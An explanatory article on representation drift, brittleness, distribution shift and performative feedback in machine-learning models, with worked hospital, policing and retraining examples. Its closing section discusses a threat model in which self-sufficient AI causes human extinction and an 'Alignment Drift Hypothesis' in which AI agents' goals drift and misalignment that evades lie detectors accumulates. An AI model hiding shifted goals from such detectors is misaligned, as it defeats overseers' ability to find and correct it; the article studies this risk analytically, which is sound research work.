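# Representation drift and brittleness in AI models exposed to new data and feedback

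## What it means for a representation to track something in the world

A machine-learning model turns each input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a sentence, into a pattern of internal activity called a representation, and computes its output from that pattern. In a model that works, the representation varies with something outside the model, such as how ill the patient is or whether the sentence is true. This correspondence comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit many past examples. The correspondence can weaken after training because the world changes, developers retrain or replace parts of the model, or people begin to act on its outputs.

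A representation is brittle if it stops tracking something in the world when the unchanged model meets inputs that differ from its training data. Representation drift is change over time in how a model encodes the same thing, usually because of further training. The two have different causes, though they are easy to confuse, and drift is often harmless.

### Inputs, readouts and referents

Write x for an input and f for the encoder, the part of the model that converts inputs into internal activity. The representation is then z = f(x), a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Something has to use z, and that something is the readout, g. It may be the model's own later layers, a separate classifier that a researcher has attached, or a doctor who looks at a score and decides what to do. The referent, R, is the thing or property in the world that people intend z to stand for. Validity is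 how well the representation, as its readout uses it, agrees with the referent on the data the model is meeting now:

validity at time t = average agreement between g(f(x)) and R, over the cases that occur at time t

The encoder, the readout, the mix of cases, and the referent can therefore each change. A finding that "the representation has changed" concerns only the encoder.

The definition includes the readout because carrying information is too weak a condition for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of information, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, or average surprise. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020)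 shows that, under a mild assumption, the internal vectors of language models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. If carrying information were enough, the raw text would represent the grammar as well as the model does. The model contributes a form that some particular readout can use. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds an account of representation in language models around this point, holding that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

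### How a representation can be of something and wrong about it

The rings of a tree stump mean that the tree was a certain age. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that it cannot be false. If smoke in the forest naturally means fire, there was a fire. A belief or a risk score, however, can be wrong about the thing it represents. Any account of how a representation loses track of its referent must allow for this kind of error.

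A simple causal theory, on which an internal state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would normally say that Joan has made an error, but on the causal theory her state represents "a cat or a small fox" and is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it applies equally to machines. Anything a model responds to by mistake can be added to the description of what its internal state represents, so that no model is ever wrong.

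Fred Dretske explained misrepresentation by appealing to function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and things with functions sometimes fail to perform them. In his own test case, certain ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't settle which function they have, because the two went together and it favoured both.

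Training data pose the same difficulty because they nearly always contain correlates, also called shortcuts or proxies. These are features that accompany the referent in the examples but are distinct from it. If a correlate and the referent were always present or absent together in training, we cannot tell from the training data which one the model has learned to detect.

Ruth Millikan put more weight on whoever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only when there is danger, and on her account the splash signals danger because diving in response to it has helped in the past, even if it is sometimes a false alarm. The beaver that splashes corresponds to the encoder f, and the beavers that dive correspond to the readout g. In Nicholas Shea's related account, a system performs a task through internal processing of representations that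 stand in exploitable relations to the world, and learning can stabilise such arrangements much as natural selection does.

Harding turned these ideas into three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding allows for errors that arise because the encoder malfunctions, or because the inputs shift while the encoder works as before, which makes the environment "uncooperative". Most of the evidence on brittleness concerns uncooperative environments, though some philosophers would deny that the resulting errors are misrepresentations.

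Researchers usually test the information criterion with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activity. They collect z for many inputs whose correct labels they know, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the common linear version, which maps the vector to a probability for each class and helps researchers locate a kind of information within a model. A successful probe sets a minimum for the mutual information between z and the property, but it does not show that the model uses that information. To test this, Harding proposes altering z so that plausible probes can no longer read the property, leaving the rest of z unchanged, and checking whether the model's performance degrades. Because a probe is not part of the model, it can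 fail while the model's later layers still work correctly, or vice versa.

There is still no agreed theory of tracking. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that tracking theories struggle with constant errors. If objects have no colours, colour experience is wrong in the same way every time, but a theory that derives content from a history of successful tracking has trouble accounting for this error. A model trained on systematically wrong labels is a close machine analogue. There is also a dispute over what language models represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds no special barrier to their representing the world, if representing means carrying information. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that they directly represent only a class of appropriate text, one that their makers have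 constructed.

In practice, one can avoid the dispute by stipulating the task, as Harding does. If doctors use a score to decide whom to treat for infection, then the score refers to infection, whatever the training data rewarded, and it is wrong when it fails to track infection.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital model estimates a patient's risk of infection only from whether a doctor has ordered a certain blood test. In the training data, 10% of patients have an infection, and doctors order the test for 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 90 infected and 90 uninfected people have an order, so an order means a 50% risk. The model learns to output 50% when there is an order and about 1% when there isn't.

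Then the hospital makes the test nearly routine, and doctors order it for 95% of infected patients and 60% of the others. Infection is no more common than before, and the model has not changed.

| Per 1,000 patients | Training data | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Tests ordered | 180 | 635 |
| Infected among those with an order | 90 (50%) | 95 (15%) |
| Model's estimate for a patient with an order | 50% | 50% |
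| Infections implied by the model's estimates | 100 | about 322 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The last two rows show two standard measures of a classifier's performance. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It has worsened sharply, and the model's estimates now add up to three times the true number of infections. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It has also fallen a long way. Calibration can worsen while AUC stays the same. If infections had doubled to 20% while doctors kept their old habits, AUC would have stayed at 0.90, but an order would have meant a 69% risk, so the model's estimate of 50% would have been too low.

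Adjusting the readout to output 15% for an order would restore calibration. It would not change the AUC, because the order itself has become a worse sign of infection. By the formula above, an order used to carry about 0.21 bits of information about infection and now carries about 0.04, and a new readout cannot recover the lost information.

Medical records reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' health. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common types of laboratory test across all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in a year. For 233 of the 272, whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with the odds of survival. In 118 of the 174 tests for which the study compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Sicker patients also have more data in their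 records. Among 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic services, *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) counted 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in a group with severe illness as in the healthiest group. A model with access to such records will almost certainly pick up doctors' habits along with patients' conditions, and hospitals can change those habits with a new policy.

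The example also illustrates three kinds of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its meaning, as when more patients arrive with an order and an order still indicates a 50% chance of infection. In label shift, the referent becomes more or less common but its signs stay the same, as when infections double and doctors order tests just as before. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and the correct answer changes, as it did under the hospital's new policy. These categories overlap somewhat. Doubling the infections also raised the chance of infection given an order from 50% to 69%, so an observer who looked only at that figure could not tell label shift from a change in ordering policy.

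### Five routes to failure

The most direct way for a representation to stop tracking something is for the inputs or the referent to change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a medical society redefines a disease. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) includes a checklist that prompts clinicians to ask whether there are new data-acquisition devices upstream of the model. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* gives a hypothetical example of a change as small as one word. Someone renames "fever" as "pyrexia" in a records system's drop-down menu, and the entry may then no longer reach an algorithm that uses raised temperature to predict sepsis.

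A correlate can also stop being associated with the referent, as the blood test did. Each input may still look ordinary. A record with a test order resembles thousands in the training data, so a check for unusual individual patients would find none. Detecting the change requires knowing who turned out to be infected, or at least noticing that orders have more than tripled.

Developers sometimes update a model without updating its readout. The most common kind of update is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on worked examples (supervised) or on rewards (reinforcement learning). Fine-tuning can move the internal pattern for "infected", while a probe fitted before the update still reads from the old location. In Yetman's example, a walker can use a map of Toronto to reach the right street reliably, but a walker who lines up its compass rose backwards will go wrong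 just as reliably, even though the map is equally good in both cases.

The surrounding context can change what the same internal activity means, without any update to the model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then gave the model a pre-written conversation about its own consciousness. Afterwards, the factual answers to questions on that topic lay on the "non-factual" side, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they had been.

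Finally, a model's outputs can create a feedback loop by changing the world or the data on which developers next train it. If the hospital's alerts prompt doctors to order the blood test for every patient with a high score, the model alters the ordering pattern it depends on. Loops also occur within training. Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model to predict human approval, then use its score as the training target for another model. As the second model learns to score well, its outputs change, and the reward model must soon judge text unlike anything in its own training data. Approval correlated with quality in that data, but the correlation may not hold for the new text.

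### Brittleness, drift and loss of validity

The hospital model is brittle. Its encoder and readout stayed fixed, but its validity fell when the cases changed. The representation did not drift, so comparing this month's weights with last month's would have shown no difference.

Drift without loss is just as easy to construct. Suppose the model stores an order as 1 and its absence as 0, and an engineer swaps the two. If the engineer also swaps the readout, every internal value changes but every output stays the same. The equivalent in a large model is to replace z with Az, where A is any invertible transformation, such as a rotation, and have the readout undo A first. Further training can produce changes that are harmless in the same way. But if the engineer swaps the code and forgets the readout, the model gives its 50% to patients without an order and its 1% to patients with one. The encoder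 changes in the same way in both cases, so how far a representation has moved is weak evidence about its validity until someone checks what depends on it.

Drift can also restore a representation's validity. A hospital that retrains its model after the change in policy alters the encoding on purpose, and a model that never drifted in a changing world would become steadily less valid.

The conversation experiment is strictly a case of brittleness, though it looks like drift. The encoder was the same function throughout, but a language model's input is the whole conversation so far, and these inputs had moved away from those on which the researchers fitted their classifier. Testing the classifier at the end of long conversations would therefore reveal the problem, while comparing versions of the model never would.

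### Frozen models and models that learn in use

How long a test stays informative depends partly on when feedback changes the model's weights. For most large language models, this happens in batches. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights do not change while people talk to the model. The developer collects their feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and releases it. Outsiders have little information about how often developers do this.

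Many products have a memory or retrieve documents, so they appear to learn from their users. These features add text to the model's context without changing its weights. This makes problems easier to fix, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody has a reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from the weights.

In continual learning, a model's weights keep updating while it serves users. The Oxford post contains a thought experiment, with no measurements, about a coding assistant that adjusts each time someone accepts or rejects a suggestion. Some users, most with legitimate reasons, push back when it refuses a request, and over thousands of exchanges it comes to refuse less. Evaluators tested its refusals before release, but after six months their report no longer describes how it behaves. According to the post, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived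 for frontier models, the most capable ones, as of January 2026. The mechanism is still plausible, because later learning would overwrite the same weights that encode a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

The post goes too far in the other direction when it treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. Freezing the weights stops the model from drifting away from its readout, but it doesn't protect against a new scanner, a change in ordering policy, a long conversation or a doctor who acts on the score. The hospital model was frozen the whole time it was declining. Memory widens the gap between evaluation and use because it fills the context with material that no evaluator saw before release. Batch updating also creates a feedback loop, though a slower one, because users respond to one version and the developer trains the next on their responses. Each release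 therefore needs two checks, one of the new model's behaviour and one of every probe or threshold fitted to the old model.

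## What theory says about shift and feedback

### Why training data do not fix the referent

When a correlate always accompanies its referent in the training data, those data cannot show which of the two a model has learned. More data or a careful check on held-out patients does not help if the new cases come from the same source, because an encoder that computes the correlate makes no errors on them, and neither does one that computes the referent. If the correlate and the referent later disagree in 30% of cases, the encoder that computes the correlate is wrong in those cases, while the other is still always right.

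*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns then depends on choices that have little to do with the task, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/duration, and only that difference can be estimated from case counts. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a duration of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a duration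 of 2 days. The two versions fit the early counts equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on which duration the fitting procedure happened to start from. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which version is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would, because it adds information that the training data lack.

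The same thing happens with real data. Polygenic risk scores predict a trait from many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are so closely correlated that a developer usually keeps one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on other British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean identical order).

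A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that large networks are especially vulnerable to shift. It analyzes a simplified neural network with a random first layer, in the limit of very large size. Networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary test data, but for each trained network, a small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and leaves an independently trained network almost unaffected. Because an adversary chooses the shift, the result shows that the vulnerability exists but doesn't estimate how often such shifts would occur naturally.

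Underspecification differs from a case in which a model must use the correlate to achieve the best accuracy on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that was absent from the photograph, in which case the most accurate model on that data had to use the ink. Every training run should then share the defect, whereas underspecification makes runs differ from one another. Developers can therefore look for underspecification by retraining several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results on deliberately altered data. Disagreement is good evidence that the data left something open, but agreement is weaker evidence that they did not, since all the runs may have learned the same shortcut.

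### Drift without loss

Training data can also determine what a model should output without determining how it encodes its inputs. Neuroscientists who track the same neurons over weeks or months have found that the activity evoked by a familiar stimulus gradually changes while the animal performs as well as before. They call this representational drift. Its causes are still uncertain, but candidates include continued learning and random turnover of connections between neurons.

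Pashakhanloo's *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* derives the same effect in small artificial networks that keep learning after reaching their best performance. The simplest network takes n inputs and computes m outputs. It learns to keep the m directions in which the data vary most and to suppress the rest as irrelevant. Rotating all the outputs together preserves all the information, so a continuous family of solutions is equally good, and no error signal holds the network at any one of them.

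The push comes from the irrelevant part of the data. An input that is purely relevant causes no change in a network that has already converged, and neither does one that is purely irrelevant. An input with both parts changes the weights by an amount proportional to the product of the two. These small changes accumulate as a random walk through the family of solutions, at a rate of approximately

drift rate ≈ η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

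where η is the learning rate, or size of each update, and λ is the variance of the irrelevant data, which the formula assumes to be small. Halving the learning rate cuts the drift to an eighth. Doubling the irrelevant variance makes it four times as fast. The source of the data never changes, so this drift needs no shift in the world at all.

Pashakhanloo found the same pattern in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressing and reconstructing weights change together, so the model's own readout still matches the representation, but a probe fitted earlier is not updated with them. The derivations cover mainly linear networks that learn from one example at a time, and they do not apply to a frozen model, whose weights no longer change.

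A rotation in two dimensions shows what happens to a readout that stays behind. Let the first coordinate of the representation hold the signal s, such as severity of illness, and let the second hold some unrelated quantity u. A fixed readout takes the first coordinate. If the encoder then rotates by an angle φ, the readout receives

s cos φ − u sin φ

| Rotation | Share of the signal kept (cos φ) | Share of the unrelated quantity picked up (sin φ) |
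|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 30 degrees the readout keeps 0.87 of the signal but also picks up half of the unrelated quantity. At 90 degrees it picks up none of the signal, and beyond that the signal reappears with the wrong sign. The representation still contains all the information at every angle, so a newly fitted readout would work perfectly.

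This picture is simplified. If u never varied, the readout would rank patients correctly at any angle below 90 degrees, so AUC would stay at 1.0 even as the angle grew and a fixed alarm threshold missed more of them. Real representations have thousands of dimensions, and movement at right angles to a readout does not change its output. Unlike a rotation, further training can also stretch a representation or delete information from it, and no new readout can recover deleted information. How far the internal directions of language models turn during fine-tuning has to be measured.

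### Predictions that change what they predict

A deployed model can cause the shift that degrades its performance. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

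Their central device is the distribution map, D(θ). For each possible setting θ of a model's parameters, it gives the distribution of data that will arise once somebody deploys the model with that setting. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. If it varies, a model has to be judged on the data it brings about, and the average loss on those data is its performative risk:

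PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model can be good in two ways. It is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model would do better, so retraining it returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to certify. Checking it takes one deployment and one round of retraining, whereas optimality depends on how the world would have responded to models that were never deployed.

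Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Their formulas can be illustrated with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, plus 0.1 percentage points for every percentage point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error by more than the miscalibration raises it. Performative optimality therefore rewards a model partly for making the world easier to predict, which a patient or a borrower would not necessarily want.

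Most organisations respond to shifting data by retraining, and the main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which this settles down. The world must not overreact. If the parameters change by one unit, the data may shift by at most ε units, measured by the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ, and smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by εβ/γ or less. When

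ε < γ/β

that factor is below 1, and retraining approaches a single stable point from any start. The paper also proves that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Under an additional condition on the loss, the stable and optimal points lie within a distance of each other that is proportional to ε, so a weakly performative model that has settled down is also nearly optimal.

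In a one-number example, a quantity has a mean of 10 when nobody predicts it, and deploying an estimate θ moves the mean to 10 + 0.5θ. The mean of the current data minimizes squared error, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, the estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. The distance to 20 halves each time. This matches the theorem, because β equals γ for squared error and ε is 0.5.

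| Mean after deploying θ | Estimates from a start at 0 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | approaches 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | approaches 6.67 |
| 10 − θ | 10, 0, 10, 0 | alternates for ever |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |

In the first row, 20 is both the stable and the optimal estimate (if the spread of the data stays constant). The estimate exactly matches the mean of the current data, but that mean is 20 only because of the model. Whether the estimate is still valid depends on which mean people want to know. If they want the current mean, the estimate has become more valid with every round. They may instead want the mean as it would be without the model, just as a doctor may want to know how ill a patient would be without treatment. In that case, the estimate was right after one round and has become less accurate ever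 since.

Checking predictions against outcomes will not expose this second kind of failure. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no efficient statistical test can tell the two apart. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory, by Perdomo and colleagues, cannot define the effect of deploying a model because it never considers the case in which no model is deployed. The 2024 paper adds a variable for whether the model is in use, which allows the effect to be defined. Estimating the effect in practice requires data from a time or place without the model, or assumptions in place of that data.

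The conditions of the theorem are also hard to verify for modern systems, since the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the definitions so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits networks better because people respond to a model's outputs, and rotating an encoder while adjusting the readout to match changes the weights but not the outputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory also treats each model as if it were the first one deployed, so earlier models have no lasting effect on the data. This assumption fails when, for example, a borrower's credit record still shows a default that an earlier model helped to cause. Later extensions of the theory allow for such cases.

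### Records that grow where the model looks

In the cases above, the model changed the outcome, but a model can also change only what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models this with an urn. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour represents one of two districts. Every day someone draws a ball at random, the police patrol the district of that colour, and if they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The urn represents a predictive system that sends patrols to each district in proportion to its past recorded crimes.

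Suppose the two districts have equal crime. If 60% of the balls start out red, the expected share of red balls is 60% on every later day. Red balls are more likely to be drawn and therefore more likely to be added, so more data does not, on average, correct the initial imbalance.

The distortion is worse when districts have different crime rates. Suppose district A has twice as much crime as district B, and each starts with 10 balls, which represent crime records. On average, the number of B records grows only as the square root of the number of A records. By the time A has 1,000 records, B has about 100, so A receives 91% of patrols, although two-thirds would match its share of crime. In the long run, A's share of patrols approaches 100%. This happens more slowly when the gap in crime is smaller. If A had only 10% more crime, its share would still approach 100%, but it would have reached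 only about 65% after A's records had multiplied a thousandfold. A real system might be replaced long before A received nearly all the patrols.

The police can correct for this feedback by dividing each discovered crime by the probability that a patrol would be there to discover it. Crimes in rarely visited districts then count for more, and the shares tend towards the true ones. Using crimes that residents report is a partial remedy, because reports do not depend on where the patrols are. If residents of each district report as many crimes a day as a permanent patrol would find, A's share settles at 73%, which is above its true share of two-thirds but well below the 100% it would reach without reports.

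The urn model is deliberately crude and leaves out deterrence, officers' own judgement and any trend in crime. It still shows that a feedback loop can destroy validity even when the underlying crime rate stays constant and every individual record is true.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

What doctors do with a prediction affects patients, and the usual measures of accuracy can then be misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts death, and its predictions can be self-fulfilling because a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts readmission, and its predictions are self-negating when a high score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

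An invented example shows how two responses to a model's predictions look to an evaluator. A hospital has 100 patients with a certain marker and 100 without it. Under the usual care, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second have a bad outcome, and a model correctly learns risks of 40% and 20%. Doctors then either withhold treatment from patients with a predicted risk of 40% or more, or give them extra care.

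| | Before deployment | Treatment withheld at high risk | Extra care at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes with the marker | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Bad outcomes without it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AUC of the unchanged model | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The harmful policy causes 30 more bad outcomes but raises the AUC, because it widens the gap between the groups that the model already distinguished. The beneficial policy prevents 20 bad outcomes but lowers the AUC to chance level. A hospital that kept whichever model had the higher AUC after deployment would keep the wrong one. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., *Patterns*, 2025) analyses this problem in general and shows that a model can still discriminate well after deployment even though its use harms patients.

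Checking calibration would give some warning here, because the harmful model predicted a risk of 40% and 70% of the group did badly. But retraining removes the warning. The new model learns a risk of 70%, doctors go on withholding treatment, and 70% go on doing badly. The new model is well calibrated and performatively stable, and its higher estimate seems to justify the policy even more strongly. In the other version, the retrained model learns that patients with the marker have a risk of only 20%, so doctors stop the extra care, the risk returns to 40%, and the cycle starts again. The model's accuracy doesn't show which policy helps, so the hospital has to compare outcomes with and without the treatment among similar patients.

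### When the world moves as well

Performative prediction in its original form makes the model the sole cause of change, which is rarely true. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two sources. At time t a share α of the data comes from an outside process that ignores the model, and the rest responds to it:

data at time t = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × outside data

The condition for successful retraining then relaxes from ε < γ/β to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share at any time. In the first table, the estimates grew without limit when the mean was 10 + 1.2θ. If half the population never reacts and keeps its mean of 10, this weakens the feedback: the overall mean becomes 10 + 0.6θ, and retraining converges to 25.

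Outside change adds its own loss because it moves the stable point. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss from retraining by an amount that grows with the distance the stable point moves. Retraining keeps up with slow change but fails when the changes are large and unpredictable. Feedback also makes the model lag further behind. Suppose the baseline of 10 rises by 1 each round. With no feedback, a model trained on the previous round is always 1 too low. If deploying θ also adds 0.5θ to the mean, the error settles at 2, because each rise in the baseline raises the next estimate, which raises the mean again.

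Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what survives when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for each item is a part that does not depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, plus a multiple b of the model's own prediction. A video's watch time, for instance, might depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which follows the prediction. Adding a penalty δ for large predictions turns each round of retraining into

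new prediction = (stable signal + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any strength of feedback. The predictions approach the stable signal divided by (1 + δ − b), which preserves their ratios but gets their scale wrong. If one video is twice as good as another, its predicted watch time is twice as long.

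This result is more hopeful than the urn's, and it rests on different assumptions. Hardt lets the model change how often each kind of item appears, provided that none disappears and the outcome for each is still measured. Police records don't meet these conditions, because the number of records is itself taken as the measure of crime. The proportions are also preserved only if b is the same for every item. Hardt shows that when feedback varies, each item is rescaled by its own factor, which can reverse their order. For example, if a video of quality 2 has a feedback of 0.2 and a video of quality 1 has a feedback of 0.7, then without a penalty the predictions settle at 2.5 and 3.3, so the worse video ranks higher. A platform that promotes some kinds of video more aggressively than others would have this kind of uneven feedback.

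An organisation that kept its first three estimates could use the same equations to recover the original 10 after retraining had obscured it. In the one-number example, retraining produced 0, 10 and 15. The second step was half as large as the first, so the feedback is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 times the first estimate, 0, from the second estimate, 10, gives a baseline of 10. The organisation would have to be sure that the baseline had not changed between rounds. If it had risen from 10 to 11, the estimates would have been 0, 10 and 16, and the method would have put the feedback at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

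A related problem is to work out how much of an observed change in a representation came from the world and how much from the model. *Causal Analysis of Representation Drift for Robust Deployment* does this by treating the encoder as one cause among others in a causal model and asking what would have happened if only the data, or only the encoder, had changed. The answer can depend on which change is counted first. Suppose an encoder multiplies its input by 1, and later by 2, while the average input rises from 10 to 15. The average representation then rises from 10 to 30. If the world changes first, it accounts for 5 of the 20 units and the encoder for 15. If the encoder changes first, each accounts for 10. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over the possible orders and here assigns 7.5 to the world and 12.5 to the encoder. A developer can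 use this split to decide whether to look for a change in the data source, such as a new scanner, or a faulty model update. Where there is feedback, the split needs to be interpreted with care, because the earlier model may have caused part of the change in the world.

### Two arguments about the long run

Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety and builds on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that no finite system can keep modelling its effects on a world more complex than itself. To control its effects, a machine must sense its surroundings, predict what its actions will do, compare the results with its goals and correct the difference. Each step handles only a tiny part of what physically happens, and some of the remaining effects help the machine's components to persist or multiply. Over time, according to Ellen, selection favours those effects, whatever goals the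 machine had at first. Because hardware works well in conditions that would kill people, he concludes that self-sufficient artificial intelligence would eventually cause human extinction and that no method of control could prevent it.

The first step is correct, since a machine cannot contain a complete model of a world that includes the machine. But control seldom requires a complete model. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without modeling individual air molecules, because temperature is the only variable that matters for its purpose. Retraining in the one-number example works the same way. It reaches 20 by repeatedly measuring the mean, with no model of how people respond to its estimates. An advanced machine would likewise need to track the variables that human survival depends on, such as temperature and air composition, and anything that could change them too fast to correct.

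Ellen answers that a thermostat has a fixed design and a known task, whereas a machine that learns and rebuilds itself will have effects that nobody listed in advance. This argument has some merit. The retrained estimate drifted away from the original 10 because nobody was measuring it, and controlling a measured variable guarantees nothing about the others. But a proof of impossibility must also show that the dangerous effects cannot be detected through any manageable set of measurements, that they build up in a harmful direction instead of cancelling out, and that selection outpaces every possible correction. Ellen supports these premises with analogies from evolution but has not proved them, and they may hold for some machines and not for others.

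Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a narrower claim, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system with the intended goals will generally drift away from them after enough modifications, even if developers select at each step for good results on fixed and imperfect tests. In their scenario, AI agents with long-term memory keep changing as their memories grow. Developers use lie detectors to find agents whose goals have shifted, then correct them. They never correct the agents that the detectors miss, so undetectable misalignment slowly becomes more common.

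Errors can be corrected repeatedly, but how well this works depends on whether successive checks miss the same faults. Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault and each check catches 90% of faults. If every check has a fresh chance of catching old faults, few survive for long, and the chance that one is present after a given check stays near 0.1%. If instead the 10% that are missed are faults the checks can never detect, they accumulate, and after 1,000 updates there is a 63% chance that at least one is present. The rotation example gives a reason to worry about this second case, because a fixed detector is a fixed readout, and continued training can carry the representation away from it. Developers who refit their detectors, or add new ones that work differently, move back towards the first case.

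It is less clear whether there is any steady pressure towards hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues base the case for it on a counting argument, that there are many more ways for a model to be misaligned and hide it than to be aligned. As far as they know, nobody has tested this. They also raise the best objection, which is that hidden misalignment is a highly specific condition too, so random change might destroy it as easily as it destroys alignment. Pashakhanloo's networks drift indefinitely and stay equally good, which shows that endless drift need not make a model worse.

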